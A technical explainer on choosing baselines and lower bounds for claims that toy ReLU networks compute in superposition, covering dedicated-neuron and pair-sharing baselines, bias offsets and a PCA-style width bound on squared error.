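# Choosing baselines for claims that small neural networks compute in superposition

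## What is claimed when a small network is said to compute in superposition

A neural network layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of its input than it has nonlinear neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks from their weights and activations. If large networks compute this way, examining their neurons one at a time will not reveal what they do. Large networks are hard to check, so researchers look for the effect in toy networks with a few dozen neurons, where they choose the task and know every function the network should compute. The usual evidence is a low loss, meaning a small average error on the task.

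These toy networks have few parts. A feature is one input variable, a number x_i that is usually zero and occasionally not. When it is non-zero it is active, which happens with a small probability p, and inputs made of such features are sparse. A hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W_in. Each neuron then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix, W_out, forms every output as a weighted sum of the neurons' values, a step known as a linear readout. The whole network is one line:

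ŷ = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

All the nonlinearity sits in the neurons, so their number measures what the network has to spend on nonlinear functions.

### Storing features and computing functions

The word "superposition" first described storage. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, for instance 20 features in 5 dimensions. With dense inputs, the networks kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. With sparse inputs, they kept more than 5, along overlapping directions. Because of this overlap, when one feature is active, the others look faintly active too. A negative bias (an added constant) and a ReLU at the output removed most of that faint signal. The experiments compared these networks with a linear model, the same network without the final ReLU, which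 never kept more features than it had dimensions.

That task doesn't require the network to compute a new function, since the desired output is a copy of the input. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does. This takes two ReLUs per feature if every feature has its own circuit, but they found solutions in which features shared neurons. A layer wide enough to store its inputs may also be far too narrow to compute with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that the width needed to store yes/no features grows only with the logarithm of their number, as long as few are active at once. For computing, it reports a much steeper bound, due to Micah Adler and Nir Shavit. A single architecture that can be set to output any ordered list of d′ pairwise ANDs needs a width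 of at least the order of √(d′ log d′), given a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision per weight. This bound applies to the whole family of tasks and does not constrain any single function.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the term's current meaning. Its main example is computing the AND of every pair of m yes/no features. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 features, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The superposed network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for each pair averages all neurons connected to both features. Some of those neurons also fire for other pairs, but this is rare when inputs are sparse,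 and averaging reduces its effect.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, frame the general question as whether a model can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse. The question is about nonlinear functions because a network can compute linear ones without any ReLUs. Sparsity matters because functions can share a neuron only if they are rarely active at the same time.

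Saying that a network computes in superposition does not specify how accurately it must compute each function, but Hänni and colleagues require a readout whose error stays below a tolerance ε for every function on every admissible input. Trained toy networks rarely come with such a guarantee, because training minimizes average error, not worst-case error. There is no natural threshold at which an average error counts as success, so these experiments need baselines.

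### The compressed-computation model

The argument over trained examples is largely about one network, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) originally built in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. A good test needs a network whose correct parts are known in advance and do not coincide with its neurons. A network with 50 neurons and 100 separate functions to compute meets both conditions, because it should have one part per function and those parts have to share neurons.

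The data are simple. There are 100 features, each active with probability 0.01, and an active feature takes a value drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. On average one feature is active per input. The network processes such an input in four steps:

1. A fixed random matrix W_E gives every feature its own direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Training does not change this embedding.
2. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from that space and writes its result back into it.
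3. A residual connection, also called a skip connection, carries the embedded input past the layer and adds it to the layer's result.
4. The transpose of W_E reads out each feature's output along the direction on which the feature came in.

The target for output i is x_i + ReLU(x_i), and the loss is the mean squared error. Written out, the network is

ŷ = W_Eᵀ W_E x + W_Eᵀ W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

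The skip connection supplies roughly the x_i term of the target, and the neurons compute the ReLU term. The 1,000-dimensional space could hold all 100 features at exact right angles, so storage is not scarce. Random directions in this space overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Braun and colleagues chose the large space because smaller ones caused more interference between features, and because the network trained in the large space did better than a network that assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50.

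The trained network appears to share neurons among features. It treats all 100 features about alike, and several neurons contribute to each. When Braun and colleagues set a single feature to 1, the network output about 1.6 instead of the target 2.0. The skip connection supplies 1.0 of that, so the neurons contributed about 0.6 instead of the required 1.0. The network could therefore meet the standard of Hänni and colleagues only with a tolerance above 0.4. That is a loose tolerance, because a constant 0.5 in place of every ReLU would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

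Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than the latter term implies, though they could not confirm this. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the network's low loss to noise in its labels. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then retrained a cleaned-up version with a different loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*.

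### Why a loss value alone shows nothing

Suppose a network with two neurons has to output the ReLU of each of three features. One solution uses the first neuron for feature 1 and the second for feature 2, and always outputs zero for feature 3. It computes two functions with two neurons, without sharing either neuron between features. Its loss is still tiny, because nearly every target is zero when features are active one time in a hundred. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 0.0017, and the two-neuron solution has a third of that, about 0.0006.

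Another solution keeps the first neuron for feature 1 and has the second neuron add features 2 and 3 and send half the sum to each of their outputs. Suppose only feature 2 is active, with a positive value. Output 2 then gets half of that value when it should get all of it, and output 3 gets half when it should get nothing. Each squared error is a quarter of the squared error from ignoring feature 2, so together they come to half. The same happens when only feature 3 is active. Apart from the rare inputs on which both features are active, the total squared error over the two cases equals the first solution's squared error from dropping feature 3.

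So a network that shares a neuron and one that does not can have almost the same loss. Neither computes three functions, since the second neuron in the sharing network responds identically to features 2 and 3. A loss of 0.0006 is informative only once we know that two neurons can reach it by such simple methods. With 100 features and 50 neurons, there are more of these simple methods, and some are hard to guess.

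### Reference solutions, bounds and hand-built networks

A reference solution is a fully specified set of weights, or a fitted simple model, that does not compute in superposition. Examples are the linear model of Elhage and colleagues and the solution that gives one neuron to each of 50 features. A trained network should reach a lower loss than the reference solution. A lower loss rules out that explanation but no other simple one, so a claim of superposition is only as good as the strongest reference solution it has been tested against.

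A bound is a loss that no network of a stated kind can go below, though there may be no network that reaches it. It limits how much a network can improve on the reference solutions. If little improvement is possible, a low loss can't be strong evidence. A bound also helps check the experiment, because a measured loss below it points to a mistake in the calculation, too small a test sample, or some resource of the network that the calculation left out.

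People can easily mistake a reference solution for a bound. The intuition that 50 neurons can't do better than 50 exact ReLUs applies only to solutions in which every function is either exact or missing. A network might instead get all 100 functions slightly wrong, and calculating is the only way to find out whether it does better.

A hand-built superposed solution is a network whose weights someone has chosen so that its neurons demonstrably share work, as in the AND network of Hänni and colleagues. It proves that a superposed solution exists at a given size, and it shows what loss and what pattern of weights to expect from one. Shi and colleagues point out that the formal constructions don't guarantee that training will find such a solution. A trained network may compute in superposition less well than the hand-built one. It may also match the hand-built loss by a different mechanism, which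 is why Shi and colleagues want any comparison of losses backed by a check of the mechanism.

### What to write down before calculating a baseline

Each of these comparisons is a number, and the number depends on choices that papers sometimes mention only in an appendix.

- The input distribution comes first. Braun and colleagues used p = 0.01, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used p = 0.02. For 100 independent features this raises the share of inputs with two or more active features from 26% to 60%, and those are the inputs on which shared neurons collide. The range matters even more. Elhage and colleagues drew their stored features from [0, 1], and on that range ReLU(x) is simply x, so that "100 ReLU functions" would contain nothing nonlinear.
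- The target has to be the one the neurons really face. In the compressed-computation model the skip connection delivers W_EᵀW_E x, which is close to x but not equal to it. Bhagat and colleagues subtract this from the target and find that the neurons are left with ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M = I − W_EᵀW_E lets other features leak into each label. A baseline calculated for clean labels, with M = 0, belongs to a different task.
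- The loss needs its exponent and also its averaging rule. Bhagat and colleagues divide the mean squared error by p, and on that scale an ignored feature costs 1/6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot the error only over samples in which the feature is positive, and there the same ignored feature costs 1/3. All-zero inputs are another trap. They make up 37% of the data at p = 0.01, and leaving them out raises the average loss of a network without biases by more than half.
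- The list of resources should cover everything that can shape the output apart from the hidden neurons: biases, skip connections, and any nonlinearity at the output.

Resources deserve the most care, because any of them can account for results that a reader would otherwise credit to superposition. A trainable skip connection can supply the linear term of every ReLU without using a neuron, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. A ReLU on each output helps even more. It adds 100 nonlinearities to the 50 in the hidden layer, which then only has to pass 100 features through 50 dimensions, and this is the storage problem again. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues had such output ReLUs, so the number of hidden neurons understates their resources. The version of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is easier to account for because it has only 50 ReLUs and two trainable matrices, with a linear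 readout and no embedding, skip connection or biases.

A baseline must be allowed the same resources as the network. If it has fewer, the network may beat it only because of a bias or a skip connection. If it has more, it may beat a network that does share its neurons. These resources include everything the architecture can do, which is sometimes more than its description suggests. The networks of Bhagat and colleagues have no biases, but some appeared to add a rough constant to the outputs of features they had otherwise dropped, by giving those outputs small positive weights from all the neurons, so that any active features raised them slightly. A fair baseline for a bias-free network may use the same method.

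## Dedicating neurons to the most important features

The simplest way to use 50 neurons on 100 ReLU functions is to compute 50 exactly and output zero for the rest. The papers on the compressed-computation model call this the naive baseline. "Dedicated-neuron baseline" is more descriptive, because each neuron is used for only one feature. Shi and colleagues similarly measure the benefit of superposition in storage by comparing a representation with the best one of the same width whose feature directions don't overlap.

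### Where 0.0833 comes from

For k = 1 to 50, neuron k reads feature k with weight 1 and writes to output k with weight 1. All other weights are zero. The first 50 outputs are then exact on every input, however many features are active at once, so all of the loss comes from the 50 dropped features.

When a dropped feature is active, the output misses its target by ReLU(x). The value x is uniform on [−1, 1], a distribution with density 1/2, and its negative half contributes nothing:

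E[ReLU(x)²] = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6

Half of the features cost 1/6 each time they are active and the other half cost nothing. The average is 1/12, or 0.0833, which is the figure Bhagat and colleagues use. For m neurons and n features, with m no larger than n, the loss per active feature is

L/p = (1 − m/n)/6

L/p does not depend on the feature probability p, so this baseline is a horizontal line on a plot of L/p against p. The raw mean squared error rises with p, from 0.00083 at p = 0.01 to 0.0017 at p = 0.02.

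The formula can also convert a loss into a number of features. A dedicated solution with a given L/p serves n(1 − 6L/p) features, so with 100 features each neuron lowers L/p by 1/600, or about 0.0017. A trained 50-neuron network that ends at 0.085 has the same loss as a dedicated solution with one wasted neuron. In the blog-post version of the work by Bhagat and colleagues, Jai, Sara and Stefan put the loss of the compressed-computation model at about 0.06. A dedicated solution would need 64 neurons to reach that loss on clean labels, and the model has 50, so its loss looked like evidence of superposition. But the model's labels were noisy, so the 0.0833 baseline for 50 dedicated neurons does not strictly apply. Bhagat and colleagues kept the baseline in their plots of noisy-label results for comparison with the original paper, but did not work out the loss of a dedicated solution adjusted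 to the noise.

### Features of unequal importance

Many toy tasks give each feature an importance I_i, a number that multiplies its squared error in the loss. Dropping feature i then costs I_i E[y_i²], where y_i is the target for that output. If the network can output a constant in place of zero, the cost falls to I_i Var(y_i). For rare features the two are almost the same, and for a ReLU target at p = 0.01 they differ by 0.4%. The recipe is therefore to

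1. multiply each feature's importance by the variance of its target,
2. give neurons to the m features with the largest products,
3. add up the products of the rest.

The variance has to be that of the target. A feature that only takes negative values may vary a lot, but its ReLU is always zero, so dropping it adds no error.

Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features the same sparsity and range, so ranking them by importance was enough. When features also differ in how often they are active or how large they get, shortcuts go wrong. Suppose a network has two neurons for four features, and an active feature is uniform on [−a, a], so that dropping it costs I × p × a²/6:

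| Feature | Importance I | Feature probability p | Range a | Cost if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| C | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| D | 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0100 |

Dedicating neurons to the most frequent features, A and B, gives a baseline loss of 0.0150, summed over the four outputs. The correct choice is C and D, which gives 0.0058. A trained network with a loss of 0.010 would be a third lower than the first baseline but about 70% higher than the correct one, so its loss would not be evidence of superposition.

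Some functions need more than one neuron, so the ranking should use the reduction in error per neuron. For example, the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues had 40 neurons for 100 features, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. An exact absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 dedicated neurons can compute it for the top 20 features. The remaining 80 hold 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the total importance. The dedicated solution therefore removes nearly 99% of the weighted error, and superposition can improve the loss only by reducing the rest. When importance falls this steeply, total loss is very weak evidence about whether neurons are shared.

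Elhage and colleagues caution that losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable, since changing the sparsity changes the task. Calculating a separate baseline for each level avoids this problem, because the network and its baseline are then compared on the same task.

The sum over dropped features holds even if features are correlated, since each output's expected error depends only on its own feature. But correlation can make the choice of which features to drop suboptimal. For example, if two features always take the same value, one neuron can compute both exactly, so a baseline that gives them separate neurons is too weak.

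### Adding a constant to the dropped outputs

ReLU(x) is never negative and averages p/4 over all inputs, so p/4 is a better guess than zero for a dropped feature. A network with output biases can output this average, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues gave for including a bias. Each dropped feature then adds a loss of 1/6 − p/16 per activation. Compared with outputting zero, this reduces the loss by a fraction 3p/8, which is negligible for sparse inputs but reaches 37.5% when every feature is always active.

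A network without biases can imitate this constant, as some networks of Bhagat and colleagues appeared to do. If every neuron feeds each dropped output with the same small positive weight c, that output becomes

ŷ = c (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₅₀))

where the sum runs over the served features. On dense inputs many terms are positive at once, and the sum stays close to its average, much as a constant would. On sparse inputs the sum is usually zero or a single feature's value, so it is a poor stand-in. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in a storage task. When they removed the biases from a ReLU hidden layer, networks with enough features simulated a bias by averaging over many of them.

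Let S be the sum in brackets. If the features are independent, the best weight is c = E[y]E[S]/E[S²], and the imitation achieves a fraction E[S]²/E[S²] of the loss reduction from a real bias. With m served features, this fraction is 3mp/(8 + 3(m−1)p). For 50 neurons, the imitation lowers the dedicated-neuron loss by 36% at p = 1, 17% at p = 0.5, 2.5% at p = 0.1, 0.2% at p = 0.02 and 0.06% at p = 0.01.

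Bhagat and colleagues tested the idea because networks trained on dense inputs, with p of roughly 0.2 or more, had losses below 0.0833. Those networks responded accurately to about half of their features and barely to the others. They hand-coded a dedicated solution with an offset, searched for the best offset at each feature probability, and compared the result with trained networks on clean labels. The hand-coded version matched or beat the trained ones on dense inputs. Superposition is therefore not needed to explain the low loss, although matching losses do not prove that the trained networks contain this exact mechanism. Anyone who had used the plain 0.0833 as the baseline for dense inputs would have mistaken an imitated constant for extra computation.

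By the formula above, some positive offset always helps a little, so Jai and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they report that no offset beats the plain baseline at p = 0.1 or lower. The largest gain in that range is 2.5%, which is easy to miss on a plot. A coarse search could also miss the best weights, which are only about 0.013 at p = 0.1 and 0.003 at p = 0.01. In practice, their conclusion holds for sparse inputs under squared error. The offset matters more under the fourth-power loss, where Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put its benefit at about 7% at p = 0.02.

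The case with exactly one active feature shows most clearly why an offset fails on sparse inputs. Linda and Phil explain this for features that are either 0 or 1 in a 2026 blog post on why squared error is a bad loss for toy models of superposition. If the active feature has a neuron, every dropped target is zero, so any offset is an error. If the active feature was dropped, no neuron fires, so the network has nothing to build an offset from. All of the benefit therefore comes from inputs with two or more active features.

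### Letting two features share a neuron

The pair-sharing baseline drops nothing. Each of the 50 neurons computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for its two features and sends the same fraction α of its value to both outputs, as the shared neuron in the earlier three-feature example did with α = ½. When feature 1 alone is active, with a positive value x, the two squared errors add up to

((1 − α)² + α²) x²

which is smallest at α = ½, where it equals x²/2. Averaged over x, an active feature costs half of 1/6, or 1/12. All 100 features cost the same, so the loss per active feature is 0.0833 again.

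Larger groups give the same result. If k features share a neuron, the best fraction is 1/k and the loss per active feature is (1 − 1/k)/6, which is the dedicated-neuron formula when k = n/m.

Linda and Phil found the same tie in a storage task, where a network with fewer neurons than features must reproduce a list of zeros and ones. They compared "one feature per neuron", which drops the surplus features, with "one neuron per feature", which lets features share neurons. The two have equal squared error when exactly one feature is active. This result carries over to the ReLU task because a ReLU neuron with a positive weight passes a single positive feature through unchanged and outputs zero for a single negative one, which is correct.

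A continuous path connects the two solutions. Suppose a neuron reads features 1 and 2 with weights cos θ and sin θ, and writes to their outputs with the same weights. The squared error is sin²θ times x² when only feature 1 is active, and cos²θ times x² when only feature 2 is active. The sum of these errors is the same for every angle from 0° (dedicated to feature 1) to 45° (equal sharing), so squared error does not favor either solution. Consistent with this, when Linda and Phil trained linear networks to store three, four or five features in two neurons under squared error, the learned directions showed no consistent pattern, and some features ended up in almost the same direction.

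The tie between sharing a neuron and dedicating it to one feature depends on the two features being equal. Suppose one feature is active twice as often as the other, and the neuron reads both with weight 1. Even with the best output weights, sharing gives a loss a third higher than dropping the rarer feature does.

The tie also depends on there being only one active feature. When both features of a pair are active and independent, pair-sharing has an expected squared error of 7/48, while dedicating the neuron to one of them costs 8/48. Sharing is better when both values are positive, because the neuron then outputs their average to each, and worse when the signs differ. Over all inputs its loss per active feature is 1/12 − p/96. The following values, calculated for 50 neurons and 100 independent features, put the baselines side by side:

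| p | Dedicated, zero for the rest | Dedicated, imitated constant | Dedicated, real bias | Pair-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0830 | 0.0832 |
| 0.02 | 0.0833 | 0.0832 | 0.0827 | 0.0831 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0813 | 0.0802 | 0.0823 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0690 | 0.0677 | 0.0781 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0531 | 0.0521 | 0.0729 |

At the sparsities used in the disputed experiments, all four baselines are within 1% of each other. A bias-free network cannot reach a loss below 0.0833 when exactly one feature is active, but it can when features are active independently, so a loss of 0.0831 at p = 0.02 would not be evidence of superposition. On dense inputs, the offset baseline is clearly the one to use.

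### Does pair-sharing count as superposition?

Pair-sharing has some of the properties that people look for in a superposed solution. Every output responds to its own feature, the error is spread evenly, and no neuron is dedicated to a single feature. If superposition is defined as any sharing of neurons, pair-sharing counts as superposition.

Linda and Phil do not count the pair-sharing baseline as superposition. They note that the term has no precise agreed definition, and they deliberately use a broad one. Their definition still excludes cases where all features have directions exactly at right angles to each other, and cases where any two features have identical directions. The baseline falls under the second exclusion because both features of a pair feed the same neuron with the same weight, which makes their directions identical.

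Their rule fits the definition based on counting functions. The 100 outputs of a pair-sharing network compute only 50 different functions, each appearing twice. By contrast, the storage networks of Elhage and colleagues could put two non-negative features into one dimension by giving them opposite signs. The sign of the stored number showed which feature was active, so a ReLU at each output could separate them. Pair-sharing has no advantage in worst-case error either. When a single feature is set to 1, its own output and its partner's are both wrong by 0.5, and a constant output of 0.5 does no worse.

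Pair-sharing is therefore best treated as a baseline. It shows that a network can treat all its features alike without computing more functions than it has neurons.

### Signs of a dedicated solution in a trained network

Bhagat and colleagues found dedicated solutions in networks trained on dense inputs, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found one at p = 0.02 when they trained on clean labels with squared error. Three measurements identify such solutions.

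- Set one feature to 1 and all others to 0, and record that feature's output. Repeat this for every feature. In a dedicated solution about half of the outputs are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.
- For each feature, multiply every neuron's input weight from the feature by its output weight to the same feature. In the dense networks of Bhagat and colleagues, a single neuron supplied nearly 100% of the required response for 50 of the 100 features. In the compressed-computation model, by contrast, several neurons together supplied about 70% for each feature.
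- Calculate the mean squared error of each feature separately, using only inputs on which it is positive. The errors should form two groups, one near 0 and one near 1/3, which is the average of x² between 0 and 1.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarize the last measurement with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the per-feature errors divided by their mean. Their network trained with squared error had a coefficient of 0.999. A perfect dedicated solution that serves half of its features has a coefficient of exactly 1, because half of the errors are 0 and half are 1/3, so their mean and standard deviation are both 1/6. If a perfect dedicated solution serves a share q of the features, the coefficient is √(q/(1−q)), so 50 neurons serving 50 of 200 features would give 0.58.

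A score near zero is harder to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treat an even spread of error as a sign of superposition, but pair-sharing spreads its error perfectly evenly, so it also scores zero. The first measurement can distinguish pair-sharing from superposition if it covers all 100 outputs, because when one feature is active in a pair-sharing network, its partner's output rises exactly as high as its own.

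## The lowest squared error a network of given width can reach

A network with fifty dedicated neurons and one with fifty shared neurons both have a loss of about 0.0833 per active feature. Under squared error, with a linear readout and independent targets, no way of sharing the neurons gives a lower loss. A short calculation gives the width bound, the lowest squared error any network with m hidden neurons can reach. A network with dedicated neurons and a constant on the remaining outputs reaches this bound exactly.

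### Three targets and a plane

Suppose a network has two neurons and three outputs, and exactly one feature is active, with value 1. The target is then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The readout multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed column of weights and adds the two results, so every output lies on one fixed plane through the origin. No such plane contains all three targets, so the network must have some error on at least one of them.

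Let u = (u₁, u₂, u₃) be the direction of length 1 at right angles to the plane. The squared distance from target i to the plane is u_i², and the three squared distances always add up to 1. Tilting the plane only moves error from one feature to another:

- With u = (0, 0, 1), features 1 and 2 are exact and feature 3 has all the error. This is the dedicated solution.
- With u = (0, 1, −1)/√2, feature 1 is exact, and features 2 and 3 have an error of ½ each. This is pair-sharing.
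- With u = (1, 1, 1)/√3, every feature has an error of ⅓. The features lie along three directions in the plane, 120° apart, which is a superposed solution.

The average squared error is ⅓ in all three cases.

### The proof for any width

The same argument works for n outputs, m neurons and any distribution of targets.

1. The output is ŷ = W_out h, where h holds the values of the m neurons. It is a weighted sum of the m columns of W_out, so it always lies in a fixed subspace of at most m dimensions.
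2. The point in that subspace closest to a target y is the orthogonal projection of y. The squared error is therefore at least the squared length of the part of y that sticks out of the subspace.
3. Let S be the targets' second-moment matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of y_i y_j. If u₁, …, u_{n−m} are directions of length 1 at right angles to the subspace and to each other, the part that sticks out has an average squared length of u₁ᵀSu₁ + … + u_{n−m}ᵀSu_{n−m}.
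4. This sum is smallest when the u's are the eigenvectors of S with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the targets are smallest on average.

With the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n ordered from largest to smallest, the bound is

E‖y − ŷ‖² ≥ λ_{m+1} + … + λ_n

The fourth step is the standard result behind principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes data by the few directions in which they vary most. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) credits Bourlard and Kamp (1988) with showing that nonlinear hidden units don't lower the minimum squared error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) therefore recommends using no activation function in an autoencoder with one narrow hidden layer. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure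 invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that the PCA solution is optimal for a linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit under any input distribution, including sparse ones.

In the ReLU task, the targets are nonlinear functions of the input, so the neurons must be nonlinear. The bound still holds because its proof uses only the targets and the readout. It applies however the values in h are computed, even if they come from a hundred-layer network or are chosen with knowledge of the targets.

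If the network can add a free constant to each output, S becomes the targets' covariance matrix. If the loss weights each squared error by an importance I_i, each target y_i has to be multiplied by √I_i before S is computed. For uncorrelated targets with a free constant, the eigenvalues are then the products I_i Var(y_i), and the bound is the sum of the n − m smallest. The dedicated solution that ranks features by these products reaches this bound, provided that one neuron can compute each function.

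### The bound on clean ReLU labels

For independent features, the target ReLU(x_i) has mean p/4 and variance p/6 − p²/16. The covariance matrix has this variance in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are equal. Adding up n − m of them and dividing by n and by p gives

L/p ≥ (1 − m/n)(1/6 − p/16)

With 50 neurons and 100 features, the right-hand side is 1/12 − p/32, which is 0.0830 at p = 0.01 and 0.0827 at p = 0.02. Dedicated neurons with a real bias have exactly this loss at every p, so no superposed solution can have a lower loss.

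Removing the biases doesn't change the bound. The second-moment matrix has an extra p²/16 in every entry, which raises only the eigenvalue for the direction in which all outputs are equal. That eigenvalue is the largest, so it isn't in the sum. A bias-free network at p = 0.02 can therefore get at most 0.75% below 0.0833, and pair-sharing gets 0.25% below it. If exactly one feature is active in every input, the off-diagonal entries of S are zero and the bound for a bias-free network is 0.0833.

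In the clean-label experiments of Jai and colleagues, no trained network beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. The bound implies that no 50-neuron network of this kind could have beaten it by more than 0.4% at p = 0.01. The result therefore isn't evidence that training failed to find superposition, since a superposed network would not have had a noticeably lower loss. The compressed-computation model's loss of about 0.06 doesn't violate the bound, because its labels contain a linear mixture of other features and so have a different second-moment matrix.

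When a measured loss on clean labels falls below the bound, something is wrong with the setup. The test sample may be too small, the labels may not be clean, or the loss may leave out some of the errors. *How a 10-Neuron Network Serves 100 Features* reports a mean squared error of 0.0742 for a network trained with the fourth-power loss at p = 0.02, against 0.1505 for ten dedicated neurons. The bound for ten neurons is 0.149. The baseline figure is consistent with the full squared error per active feature, but the trained network's figure is about half the lowest possible value.

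A likely explanation is that the write-up measured each output only on inputs where its feature was active. Dedicated neurons would still score 0.15, because all their errors occur on those inputs. A network with shared neurons also makes errors on other inputs through cross-talk, in which an active feature produces output at a different feature's position. Leaving out cross-talk can make even a useless network look perfect. If exactly one feature is active, a single neuron that sums all 100 inputs and sends the total to all 100 outputs is always right about the active feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also plotted errors only for inputs where the feature was positive, so the low values in that plot are compatible with the bound.

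### Squared error in storage tasks

In a July 2026 post, *MSE loss does not generate superposition*, Linda and Phil reached a similar conclusion for storage by comparing particular solutions. The post grew out of an experiment in which Linda trained networks to hold more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise added to the inputs. The networks used close to the smallest possible number of neurons per circuit. She had expected a compromise between using many neurons per circuit, which makes circuits easier to tell apart, and using few, which lets in less noise.

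The post considers n features that are 0 or 1. Exactly z of them are active, and every combination is equally likely. The m hidden neurons can take any values, and the readout is linear. Linda and Phil calculated the loss of three solutions. The losses given here are for one active feature, with squared errors summed over all outputs. The two solutions that tied earlier both have an expected error of (n − m)/n. The first represents one feature per neuron and drops the rest, which are a fraction (n − m)/n of all features. The second assigns every feature to one neuron, so some features share a neuron.

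In the third solution, each feature gets a random direction of length 1 in the m-dimensional space of neuron values. For each feature, the readout takes the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction and multiplies it by a constant c, which is the same for all features. The active feature's output is c, and the square of every other output averages c²/m. The error is lowest when c = m/(n + m − 1), where it equals (n − 1)/(n + m − 1).

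Random directions do worse than the other two solutions, but some superposed arrangements do better than random directions. For three features in two neurons, the post also calculates the loss of an equilateral triangle, with directions 120° apart. The best scaling factor is ⅔, so the active feature's output is ⅔ and the other two are −⅓. Each of the three squared errors is 1/9, for a total of ⅓. For four features in three neurons, a regular tetrahedron gives four squared errors of 1/16, for a total of ¼.

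| Features and neurons | Dedicated or shared neurons | Random directions | Evenly spread directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 2 neurons | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 (triangle) |
| 4 features, 3 neurons | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 (tetrahedron) |
| 100 features, 50 neurons | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Linda and Phil calculated only the two small cases of evenly spread directions, and expected the tie to hold in general but had no proof. For one active feature, they suspected something stronger, that every arrangement using all the neurons has the same loss once the readout is optimal for every feature. A result in the survey by Shi and colleagues confirms this. If the feature directions span all m dimensions, the best linear readout leaves a total error of n − m over the n features, whatever the directions are. Shi and colleagues state the result for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance,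 but the algebra is the same when one feature is active at a time. Random directions do worse in the table because their readout measures each feature only along its own direction, without correcting for overlaps with the others. Linda and Phil suspected that the cause was the single factor c, but giving every feature its own factor would still leave an error of about 0.66 for 100 features and 50 neurons.

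As with pair-sharing, the tie also holds on the ReLU task. With one active feature and the best readout, the loss is 0.0833 for any W_in with no negative weights and columns that span all 50 dimensions, even if every feature uses many neurons. So a network that only matches the dedicated baseline could still be sharing its neurons.

For z > 1 active features, Linda and Phil gave only approximate losses for the dedicated and shared solutions, did not expect all arrangements to have equal loss, and did not consider inputs with fewer than z active features. The width bound limits how much these gaps matter. For exactly z active features, it equals (n − z)/(n − 1) times the loss of one feature per neuron. With two of 100 features active, no arrangement can be more than about 1% better than dropping half the features. The possible improvement is larger in tiny networks, at 25% with two of five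 features active. If the number of active features varies, the bound can be computed from the second-moment matrix of the actual data.

Linda Linsefors, the Linda of the post, had made a similar comparison earlier, in a comment on the post by Jai and colleagues. She considered n features, each active independently with probability p, and m neurons. She estimated the error per output as np/(n + m) for random directions, and as p(1 − p)(n − m)/n for giving m features a neuron each and outputting the constant p for the rest. For 100 features and 50 neurons, she inferred that the better of the two solutions changes at p = 0.2. This seems to be a sign error. Divided by p, the first formula gives 0.67 at every p, while the second gives 0.5(1 − p), which is always lower. The second formula also equals the width bound for these targets, so no other arrangement could have a lower error.

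Linsefors also noted that her formula for random directions applies if each feature is assigned to a single neuron at random. Some features then have identical directions, and squared error penalizes this no more than it penalizes nearly orthogonal directions.

Linda and Phil also trained their two-neuron linear networks with cross-entropy, binary cross-entropy and fourth-power losses, five times for each combination of loss and task, and added a task with five features, two of them active. When one feature was active, every loss except squared error gave a clear pattern. Cross-entropy, which treats the task as picking the one active feature, separated the directions best. Binary cross-entropy, which scores each output as a separate yes-or-no question, separated three features, but with four or five it kept two and dropped the rest. With two active features, the results were irregular under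 all four losses.

The networks are very small, and Linda and Phil judged the patterns by eye from plots of the directions. They consider the calculations stronger evidence. They caution that squared error does not always push against superposition, so a network with random starting weights can end up in something like a superposed solution.

### Where the bound does not apply

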